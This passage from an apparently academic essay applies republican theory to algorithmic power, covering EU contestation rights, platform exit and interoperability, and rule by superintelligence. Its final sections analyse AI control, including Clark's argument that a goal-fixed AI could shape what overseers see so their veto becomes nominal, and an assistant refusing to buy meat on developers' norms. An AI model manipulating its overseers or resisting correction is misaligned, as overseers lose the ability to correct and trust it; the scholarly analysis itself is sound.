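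Article 86 appears to have applied since August 2026, though its starting date is less clear than it should be. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A few days earlier, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus had postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. But the text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

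In practice the applicant may have to wait much longer. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, among others. It also provides that the Act binds operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation of its present model. A court might read the Act more generously, but the argument is serious.

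The GDPR may change too. Proposed amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's November 2025 draft would let a company treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

The Digital Services Act has the most complete procedure for challenging decisions, though it doesn't cover loans. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons and say whether it used software. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified independent body for little or no money. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

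| What the person needs | GDPR, for solely automated decisions | AI Act, Article 86 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | No; a separate duty starts in December 2027 | Yes |
| Usable reasons | Procedure and principles applied to her data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Facts, grounds and any use of software |
| Standing to challenge | Yes | Only to ask for an explanation | Yes |
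| Independent reviewer | Authority or court, not the first human reviewer | No | Certified dispute body |
| Remedy | Possible, but no fixed test for reversal | No | Platform must reverse unfounded decisions; outside rulings don't bind it |
| Change to the system | Only if an authority or court orders it | No | Mostly through risk assessments and audits of the largest platforms |

### What happens when people appeal

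The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Outside bodies reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

Both figures show that a right to challenge changes many results, but neither is an error rate for all moderation, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Platforms also lose some outside cases by default when they don't supply the disputed post. The rate may be higher outside the companies because independent reviewers are more willing to find mistakes, or because the cases that reach them are stronger.

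Evidence suggests that an appeal form by itself does little for people's confidence in a decision. In an experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways of appealing against automated content moderation. No form of appeal led people to see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control, than having no appeal did. Many participants used the appeal to question the whole system, including its inconsistency and its use of software to judge posts. They wanted the power to change the system, which an individual appeal doesn't offer.

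Most appeal procedures promise a human reviewer, but people often follow software that is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

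A study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A technical fault had made the county's software show staff some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about the families and didn't have to rely on the score.

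These studies are about first decisions. A reviewer on appeal has an advantage because the applicant can tell him what went wrong. The bureau could make better use of that advantage by having him read her evidence and reach a provisional view before he sees the score. He also needs enough time and the authority to disagree, or he will probably repeat the software's recommendation.

### People who never appeal

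Appeals put the work of contesting a decision on the person it went against. Suppose a credit bureau's name-matching causes 1,000 people to be wrongly denied a loan. If one in 20 appeals and 60% of those succeed, appeals correct 30 cases and leave 970. Those 970 are unlikely to be a random selection, because people who work two jobs or keep no bank statements are less able to appeal. Appeals also burdened people in the earlier benefits and ride-hailing cases, where even those who won could have spent months without the money.

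People can't contest some harms because they have no reason to suspect them. A lender might offer one customer a loan at 9% interest and another with the same record a loan at 7%. The first customer got her loan, so she has no reason to think she was treated worse. Even if the lender fully explained her rate, she wouldn't learn what the other customer pays.

Appeals can also make a bad system look respectable. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that these policies shield faulty software from criticism, because the overseers mostly can't do what is expected of them. An agency can answer every criticism by saying that a human checks the results. Vaccaro's experiment suggests that this doesn't always reassure the public, but it may reassure a regulator or a judge.

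These are good objections to relying on appeals alone. Pettit anticipates the first by recommending measures that "ease the burden" of contesting decisions one at a time. Just as editors publish guidelines so they don't have to correct every article, governments can accept constitutional limits, consult people before acting, and hand some decisions to independent officials.

People can share the cost of a challenge by bringing it collectively. The GDPR lets them authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and allows member states to let such bodies act without being asked. A consumer association could show that name-matching had harmed hundreds of people and ask a court to have the bureau re-examine every affected record. But somebody first has to notice that the cases are connected, which is difficult if each applicant has only her own letter.

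Audits can find harms that nobody has reported. If an auditor checks 500 randomly chosen refusals and finds somebody else's debt in 50 of them, the true rate of this error among all refusals is probably between 7% and 13%. She could also compare interest rates using a random sample. If the bureau pays the auditor and can replace her, she has a reason to be lenient, so a public body should choose her, and she should be able to publish her findings.

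Prior approval shifts the burden furthest, because the bureau would have to prove that its matching worked before using it on anyone. Green similarly recommends that government agencies be required to justify an algorithm, and show that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that a regulator who has to review every model becomes too friendly with the firms that submit them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are weaker here than they sound, because providers of credit-scoring software will mostly assess their own compliance.

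Borrowers could also take part in approval. Pettit mentions the deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which about 300 randomly chosen people study and discuss a question before giving their opinions. Such a group could advise the regulator on which facts about a person a credit score may use, and its members would not need to have been refused credit first.

An applicant would still need her own right to appeal, even if an auditor established that the bureau's matching is right 99.9% of the time and a regulator approved it on that basis. Only she is likely to know that a missed payment on her record isn't hers.

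## Leaving, competition and interoperability

Someone who gets nowhere by complaining may still be able to leave. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described these as two responses to an organisation that has got worse. Customers use exit when they buy elsewhere, and voice when they complain or organise. A loan applicant can't leave a credit bureau that every lender uses, but a driver can change platforms, and a software company can change the AI model it relies on. Republican theorists disagree about how much protection the ability to leave gives.

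### Why exit limits power

The option to leave can protect people who never use it. If a platform's owner expects drivers to leave when their pay is cut, the owner has a reason not to cut it, even if he or she would like to.

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett includes dependence in his definition of domination. He holds that people are more dominated the more they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He measures this dependence by exit cost, meaning what they would expect to lose by leaving. On this view, a driver with a car loan is more dominated than an occasional driver with the same contract.

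Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) makes the fullest republican case for competitive markets. He thinks republicans have concentrated on voice and neglected exit, which matters in marriages and local government as well as at work. In a perfectly competitive labour market, an employer who offered less than the going rate would lose his staff to competitors, so he would have no power to set terms. Taylor knows that real markets fall short of this. He wants governments to promote competition and also to give people the means to leave, because a right to resign is of little use to someone who can't pay next month's rent.

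Hirschman was less confident that exit and voice support each other. A threat to leave can make a company take a complaint seriously. But the customers who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. He thought a lazy monopolist might even be glad to lose them.

### The price of leaving

Suppose a driver's platform and its rival offer equally good terms. If she moves, she loses £300 because she starts without a rating and gets worse trips for a while, and another £100 while the rival checks her documents. Her exit cost, $C$, is £400. Let $d$ be the amount by which her platform worsens her terms over the next year, and $r$ the amount by which the rival worsens its own. Over that year, she gains by leaving only if

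$$d - r > C.$$

If the rival changes nothing, her platform can take £399 from her, or about £7.67 a week, before she gains by leaving. If she could bring her ratings with her, her exit cost would fall to £100 and the platform could take only £99, or about £1.90 a week.

If every rival worsens its terms by the same amount, $d - r$ is zero, so she gains nothing by switching, even if switching is free. The companies can do this without conspiring, by watching and following one another's prices. Her only remaining option is to leave the trade. If her best alternative job would make her £2,000 worse off over the year, the platforms can take up to that amount from her before she would be better off leaving.

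| Situation | Cost of switching | Most her platform can take |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings stay behind, rival keeps its terms | £400 | Just under £400 |
| Ratings are portable, rival keeps its terms | £100 | Just under £100 |
| Ratings are portable, every rival matches the worse terms | £100 | Just under £2,000 |

The calculation covers only gradual changes to her future terms. If the platform withholds £700 that she has already earned, leaving won't get it back. The platform can also impose the exit cost on her as a penalty by closing her account.

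Personalised pay weakens the protection further. Suppose leaving a platform would cost 800 of its drivers £100 each and the other 200 drivers £400 each. If the platform has to treat everyone alike, it can take almost £100 from each of the 1,000, or nearly £100,000. If it took almost £400 each, 800 drivers would leave and it would get only about £80,000 from the rest. The drivers who can leave cheaply therefore protect those who can't. But if software can estimate each driver's exit cost and set her pay to match, the platform can take about £80,000 from each group, and the less mobile drivers lose that protection.

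### Moving data, connecting services and using several at once

Data portability lets a person take her records to another service. A ride-hailing platform, for example, can export a driver's trips, with dates and ratings, as a file that a rival can import. A dishonest driver could change a 4.6 rating to a 4.9 before the import, so the platform should add a digital signature, computed from the file with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to detect a change of even one digit.

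The GDPR gives people a right to receive data that they have provided. This right arguably doesn't cover a driver's ratings, since passengers provide those, but the EU's Platform Work Directive expressly includes ratings and reviews. A driver who moves to a rival platform still needs it to give weight to her old rating, and it may prefer its own ratings.

Interoperability means two services work together while people go on using both. If someone on a small messaging app writes to a friend on WhatsApp, her app encrypts the message with the friend's public key. Her provider's server passes it to WhatsApp's server, and the friend's app decrypts it. The two companies have to agree on a message format, a way of identifying users and a method of encryption.

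Interoperability reduces the loss of contacts, which is usually the main drawback of leaving a messaging app. Suppose a woman has 100 contacts on WhatsApp, each worth £2 a year to her, and would pay £30 a year for a rival's better privacy. If she moves alone and can reach none of them, she loses £200 a year. If she can still reach a share $s$ of them, she loses $200(1-s)$ pounds a year, so moving is worthwhile only if $s$ is above 0.85.

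Multi-homing means using several services at once. A driver can keep two apps open, and a software company can write its program to send the same request to any of several AI models. Both do part of the work of switching in advance and learn what the alternatives are like. Platforms can discourage multi-homing with loyalty bonuses. If an app pays an extra £50 for 60 trips in a week, a driver who splits 60 trips between two such apps gets neither bonus.

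| Measure | Loss that it reduces | What can still keep someone in place |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Ratings, records and settings | A rival that ignores the imported data |
| Interoperability | Contact with people who stay behind | Contacts or features that the connection leaves out |
| Multi-homing | Income and time lost during a move | Loyalty bonuses and the cost of maintaining several accounts |

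### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Meta, for example, must let smaller messaging services connect to WhatsApp free of charge if they ask. The Commission designated WhatsApp under the Act in September 2023. The duty first covered messages between two people, and it extends to groups two years after designation and to calls after four years.

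Take-up among rival apps has been slow. WhatsApp connected its first two European partners, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. A year later, Telecompaper's *WhatsApp opens group chats to people on other messaging apps* (2026) reported that Meta had opened group chats too, starting with BirdyChat, now called Balsio. Signal and Threema, two better-known apps, had declined to connect because they feared for their users' privacy. The number of connected apps is also a poor guide to how many people use the connection, because users have to opt in. If only a fifth of the woman's contacts did so, she would still lose £160 by moving.

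The DMA also requires gatekeepers to give other companies free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own services use. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings to specify what Google must do to open Android to rival AI services.

The dispute over AI assistants on WhatsApp falls under the older rules against abuse of a dominant position. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* (2026), people could use ChatGPT and other assistants inside WhatsApp until 15 January 2026, when Meta banned all except its own. Meta later offered to readmit rivals for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee so high that it still shut them out in practice. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until its investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Engadget's *EU orders Meta to stop blocking rival AI chatbots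 on WhatsApp* (2026) reported that Meta said it would appeal.

The order lets someone change her assistant without changing her messaging app. Without it, Meta could keep her on an assistant she might not have chosen, because she would be reluctant to leave the app and lose her contacts.

### Depending on someone else's model

Companies that build products on another firm's AI model also face exit costs. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the final date.

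OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reported that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply future models in the meantime. It also said it had a greater responsibility to control how Astra, its forthcoming model, is used.

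OpenAI also had a commercial interest, because its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor's products (Fortune, 2026). IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument". OpenAI may have been sincere about its reasons and still have benefited, but a republican would care less about its motives than about who could have stopped it.

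OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for ending access without setting a new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but Clubic found almost no detail about them. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

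Cursor had fairly good alternatives. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing capacity behind its Claude models in Cursor. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys, though Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that a personal key couldn't reproduce several of Cursor's most convenient features.

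Cursor's limited dependence on OpenAI limited OpenAI's power over it, and the 76 days' notice reduced that power a little more. A company that sent 95% of its traffic to OpenAI would have been in far greater trouble. But the individual developers, whose work the decision affected most directly, weren't parties to the contract and had no say in the cancellation, the extension or the new agreement.

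Suppliers can cause similar problems without any quarrel. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would retire several older models. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further for their own purposes, stop working on the same day. A customer that has kept its training examples can reuse them elsewhere, but it has to pay for the training and testing again.

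TecAdmin reports that the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini raises the price of a million tokens (pieces of words) from \$0.25 to \$1 for input and from \$2 to \$5 for output. If a small firm processes a billion tokens of input a month and gets back 100 million tokens of output, its monthly bill would rise from \$450 to \$1,500. OpenAI also sells a cheaper model that would cost the firm \$150, but the firm would have to test, on OpenAI's timetable, whether that model is good enough.

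An open-weight model reduces this dependence, because its developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Moonshot can't switch off a copy that Cursor runs itself. But governments can still put pressure on the user. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor told two committees of the US Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

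### Objections to relying on exit

Lazar doubts that competition can justify the power of the companies that run algorithmic intermediaries. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports Lazar's argument that if one company's bad conduct is acceptable because others behave better, the better companies are "subsidizing" the bad one. On this view, a platform that hides drivers' pay rules cannot defend itself by pointing to a rival that publishes them.

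Taylor could agree about the conduct and still defend competition. On his view, a rival limits what the platform can do to a driver who is able to leave, though it doesn't excuse what the platform does. This reply works when leaving is cheap, but a driver who would lose £400 by leaving still has a complaint about whatever the platform can do to her before leaving is worth that much. Her protection also depends on the rival's terms staying good, which may be entirely up to the rival.

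Network effects, which make a service more useful as others join, also make it harder to leave. A hundred friends might all prefer another messaging app, but each will stay if she expects the others to. This resembles the coordination problem that Ingham and Lovett use to explain why a crowd of strangers usually dominates nobody. Here it protects the company, because users can't easily act together against it. Interoperability is the best remedy, because it lets people leave one at a time and still message their friends. It works less well for a video platform or a marketplace, where a new competitor also needs the ranking system and the customers.

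Lazar also argues that most people can't do without algorithmic systems in daily life, and that those who leave still live with the systems' effects on everyone else. Someone who closes her Twitter account still lives in a country that Twitter may have made more polarised. Similarly, switching to another soap doesn't clean a river that the first manufacturer polluted, and a defender of markets can accept laws against pollution while still supporting competition between soap makers. People need regulation or some other collective voice to address such harms, though a platform would also lose influence if enough people left.

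Exit has an advantage over voice, however, because it also helps people who are outvoted. MacInnes worries that digital public spaces help groups force individuals to conform. Even if the users of a platform governed it democratically, a member who kept losing votes would benefit from being able to leave and take her contacts with her.

The most radical objection is that markets themselves dominate people, an idea William Clare Roberts attributes to Karl Marx in *Marx's Inferno* (2017). Even if no single employer has power over a worker, she and her employers all have to do what the market rewards. Pettit and Taylor can reply that a market price isn't anyone's will as long as nobody can control it. But people make the property and employment laws that a market depends on, and they could change them. A driver who dislikes the going rate may therefore reasonably demand a say in those laws,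 even if the rate itself puts her in nobody's power.

A driver's ability to refuse every offer matters more than the number of offers she has. A slave who could choose among ten owners each morning would probably be treated better, but he would still have a master unless he could also choose none of them. For this reason, some republicans want to combine competition with a basic income. This income would let the driver turn down every platform, but she would then depend on the government paying it, and moving to another country would cost her far more than £400.

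## Rule by a benevolent superintelligence

A driver who dislikes her platform can try another one, and someone who dislikes her government can emigrate, though that is much harder. Nobody could leave a world governed by a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than human beings at almost everything. But a superintelligence might govern better than any human government has, and some people would think that reason enough to let it.

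### The case for guardians

The idea that the wisest should rule goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it guardianship, and he sets out the case for it in an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons. According to this case, public affairs may have become too complex for democratic government. Guardians would know which ends are worth pursuing and how to achieve them, and they would have the virtue to pursue the public good.

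Dahl himself rejected guardianship and criticised it in a chapter of *Democracy and its critics* (1989). He thought political decisions always need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge. A physicist can estimate how many people a missile would kill, but her training doesn't qualify her to judge how many deaths would be too many. *The democracy and substantive justice* (Shaveko, 2024) discusses two more of his replies. Without popular control, even an elite that knows the moral truth may not act on it, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko isn't persuaded, arguing that some people are inevitably better at governing than others. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how to find them or keep them honest.

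Much of Dahl's case against guardianship depends on the failings of human guardians, so a superintelligence would weaken it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost notes that such a system might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human group could have. The case would then need other support, such as Estlund's point that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss. A surgeon who is right about an operation still may not perform it on a patient who refuses. Republicans can add that people would be in the guardian's power however well it treated them.

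### Humanity as a pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human welfare. Sparrow argues that even a friendly one would be humanity's master. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) reconstructs his argument roughly like this:

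1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. So people should not want one to exist.

A friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks a government leaves its citizens free only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If they are right, the AI would consult people only as long as it chose to.

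Sparrow argues that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to would dominate them, even if engineers guaranteed that it would never want to. To leave people free, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that the result would still be an agent. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about what is good for people.

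Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, arguing that people would know they survived only because the AI allowed it, and so would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners. He treats the test mainly as a sign of whether people feel dominated, but people who had lived under a kind AI for generations might feel at ease. A republican can reply that they would still have good reason to defer to it, but this is harder to defend when there is better evidence that the AI will never turn on them.

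Sparrow concludes that trying to make AI friendly is a distraction and that the risk of creating a superintelligence is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to one. But he allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

### God, two futures and parents

The best case matters because, if even that is bad, people can reject a project without knowing the odds. Suppose the best that could happen on a flight was a hijacking that everyone survived, and the worst was a crash. Nobody would need to know how likely each was before deciding to stay at home. If Sparrow is right that the best outcome of building a superintelligence is bad, people can reject that project for the same reason.

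Luck tests the argument by putting God in the AI's place. The philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences, and thinks that any being with the last two properties must be perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal, and consultation would depend on God's willingness to listen. God can't want anything immoral, but believers don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Sparrow's reasons therefore seem to show that people should want God not to exist, and anyone who hopes that God exists has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

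A republican can accept that conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. The parallel is also weaker as advice about what to build, because goodness is part of Swinburne's conception of God, but engineers would have to make an AI good and might fail.

Luck chooses to reject the premise that people should want to be free, at least without limit. In one imagined future, a friendly AI that can't act against human interests helps people develop technologies that slowly corrupt them. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack every civilisation that might threaten them, and they end up destroying or dominating all other sentient life. The second future is the same except that the AI can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, although its AI dominates humanity.

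On this view, people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, which means having as much freedom as possible while something can still interfere when it is right to. Preventing harm doesn't always justify interference. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

Luck finds support in Anca Gheaus's work on parents. Gheaus argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children, because without it children would lose intimacy and adequate care, but that parents should use the least dominating arrangement that provides these goods. Luck admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Parental power also ends when children grow up, and good parents prepare for that day. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper on human control of AI, quotes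 Alexis de Tocqueville, who imagined a mild, attentive government that would instead keep people "in perpetual childhood".

### Justified domination

Luck accepts that people would be less free under a benevolent superintelligence and argues that the loss could be worth it. This seems a better description than the stronger claim that a power which acts only for good reasons doesn't dominate at all. Neither the control account nor the interest account supports that claim if people can't direct the AI and nothing forces it to serve them. A justified restriction can still reduce freedom, as when a doctor rightly confines an infectious patient.

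The distinction affects what people should do, because if a loss remains, they have a reason to keep the AI's power as small as its purpose allows and to end that power when the purpose no longer applies. For example, an AI that is allowed to block an interstellar war doesn't also need the power to choose anyone's career.

The AI might not need uncontrolled power even to block the war. Before they became corrupt, people could authorise an AI to prevent attacks on other civilisations, and let later generations repeal the rule only by two votes held thirty years apart. The AI would then interfere on terms that humanity had set, as Bob does when he keeps Andrea's key. But a determined humanity could vote twice and go to war. Luck's example does show a real drawback, because people can't keep the final say and also guarantee that they will never misuse it.

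### An AI that cannot want to interfere

The hardest case for republicans is an AI that has all the power it could need but cannot want to use it against people. If Pettit would treat the AI's design like a disabling phobia, the AI might lack the power to interfere, and Sparrow seems to agree that people could then be free.

Whether a benevolent superintelligence dominates people depends on what it is unable to want. An AI that can't want to harm people may still ban mountaineering for their own good. To avoid dominating them, it would have to be unable to want to interfere without their permission. Even then, somebody has to define permission. An AI that took silence for consent could interfere extensively with people who weren't paying attention. People depend on the AI's engineers if the engineers can rewrite the definition, but if nobody can, any mistake in it is permanent, as it was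 for the tenants of the locked housing system.

| What holds the AI back | Do people depend on its goodwill? | What if its idea of their good is mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| It is unable to interfere without permission | No, if the incapacity is reliable | The error lasts unless someone can change the design |
| It has a settled wish not to interfere | Yes | The error lasts unless the AI agrees to correct it |
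| People can stop or change it | No, if they can really do so | They can correct it, or make it worse |

If an AI had left people alone for fifty years, they couldn't tell from that record whether it was unable to interfere, unwilling to, or waiting. Engineers would have to understand its design to find out. People who measure freedom by the likelihood of interference might care little whether the AI was unable to interfere or firmly unwilling to, but they too would need evidence that it would stay unwilling.

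### Control across a gap in ability

Republican theorists want restraint that people can enforce, but Rost and Clark both doubt that such restraint would survive a large gap in ability. Both papers are 2026 preprints, posted before peer review.

Rost asks whether an AI's authority could meet six requirements that people already apply to bodies such as central banks: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience. He assumes that the AI tries to do its job, that the law confines it to one task, such as checking compliance with treaties, and that human institutions can override it and must renew its mandate regularly. Even under these favourable conditions, it fails four of the six, for reasons that he thinks come from the gap between a superintelligence and humans.

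Rost thinks better institutions might deal with two of these failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of a successful AI's mandate when legislatures are tempted to hand it more and more tasks, and using several systems that check one another could avoid a dangerous dependence on one. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder, because nobody has explained how people could justify or contest decisions they can't follow. Accountability and openness to correction depend, in his view, on technical progress that may not come.

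Checks on a superintelligence would also fail together, because they all depend on overseers understanding its decisions. Legislators who don't follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her. If three such checks each independently catch 80% of bad decisions, all three miss only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. But if overseers can't understand half of the AI's decisions, good and bad alike, every check fails on that half, and together they miss just over 50% of the bad ones.

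Rost acknowledges the objection that such an AI was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between cases, but it doesn't show that control always requires understanding. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. People may be able to supervise a much more capable system where its answers are this easy to check. An economic plan is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

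Clark considers what a very capable AI with a fixed goal would have reason to do about people's power to override it. If the goal is human welfare, killing people would defeat it, but making them less likely to override the AI might not. If the goal is the summed welfare of billions, the total may barely fall when a handful of overseers lose their independent judgement. So an AI could serve everyone's welfare faithfully and still leave them with only a nominal power to override it.

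An AI can also earn its overseers' trust. Overseers who see its conduct clearly and choose not to intervene still hold a veto, but the veto has no force if the AI has shaped what they see so that they never object. They can't tell from the AI's good behaviour alone whether it has earned their trust or manipulated what they see, and their trust is worth less when they are less able to evaluate that behaviour.

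This argument has several limits, most of which Clark states. It applies only to an AI that is certain of its goal and expects nothing useful from correction. An AI that is unsure what people want has reason to welcome their veto, at least if they use it sensibly. An AI also gains little by influencing overseers who hardly ever intervene, and a system may not act on an incentive it has. But if Clark is right, developers who want people to stay in control have to make an AI value people's informed control for its own sake, because making it kind isn't enough.

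### The people who direct the AI

If an AI does whatever its owner says, the owner is the ruler, not the AI, and better techniques for making AI obedient would make the owner more powerful. A dictator normally needs soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse to obey. If AI systems replaced them, that check would disappear. *Liberty by Design* argues that laws alone couldn't restrain an executive with a superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts would need AI of their own, with people still in charge.

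Developers can also impose their values without giving any orders. In one common training method, people compare a model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In another, developers write down principles for the model to follow. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) stress that both techniques put norms into a model, but neither settles who should choose them.

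Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its norms. If this coerces the user, they say, the people who chose the norms are coercing her through the AI. But she isn't coerced if she can easily use a different assistant or walk to the shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. She might be coerced if the assistant were the only practical way to shop. A superintelligence that governed everything would leave her no alternative.

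The case for democratic alignment starts from moral disagreement. Nobody can prove which norms are correct, so developers can't justify imposing theirs on that basis. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the norms politically instead. Steingrüber and Baum think defenders of this view must show that a model's norms can coerce people, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't avoid the problem in some other way.

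None of these is easy to show. A vote needs rules, and people may reasonably reject the rules too. What everyone can agree on may be too thin to guide a model. Experts might also use a method that allows for their own uncertainty, by weighing each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose they give a 20% chance to the view that buying meat is a serious wrong, worth −10, and an 80% chance to the view that it is harmless and worth 1. The expected value is

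$$0.2 \times (-10) + 0.8 \times 1 = -1.2,$$

so the assistant should refuse. With a 5% chance instead of 20%, the result is 0.45 and it should buy the meat. The method gives the experts a reason for their choice, but the user still lives with probabilities that somebody else picked.

Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI, or several with the same values, from becoming unavoidable. Republicans would add that a single vote isn't enough, because if the world approved a superintelligence's principles once and for all, everyone born afterwards would live under norms they had no power to change.

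### Losing influence without a ruler

People could also lose control without anyone handing it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people stay wealthy through investments or a basic income while AI systems do more of the work and make more of the economic decisions. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 2,000, and the part that people direct grows from 90 to 180. People can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 90% to 9%, so businesses have much less reason to care what they want.

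This future could come about without a benevolent ruler or any single AI that plans to take over. Whether it involves domination therefore depends on whether domination can exist without a master, which is disputed. The preprint *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the forecast. But a slow loss of influence would be harder to notice than a seizure of power, and by the time people agreed that it had happened, they might have little ability left to reverse it.

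### Refusing, correcting, dividing or accepting

Sparrow's remedy is to refrain from building a superintelligence. This protects people's freedom most directly, but they would give up whatever cures and wealth a superintelligence might bring. A ban has to bind every capable developer, and the authority that enforces it needs considerable power of its own, though people know more about controlling such an authority than a superintelligence.

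Keeping AI systems correctable preserves more of the benefits. Clark describes the task as keeping the human veto easy to use and hard to evade. It is difficult to know when to stop increasing capability, because each more capable system may be harder to check than the last. A cautious version would allow a more capable system only after overseers had shown that they could detect and reverse the current system's mistakes.

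Dividing control of AI makes it harder for any one person or company to rule through it. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg defends democracy on similar grounds, as the political order that a single group is least likely to capture. But several superintelligences could restrain one another and still leave people subject to all of them. Dividing control helps people only if they can use one system's findings against another, and they may be unable to tell which system is right.

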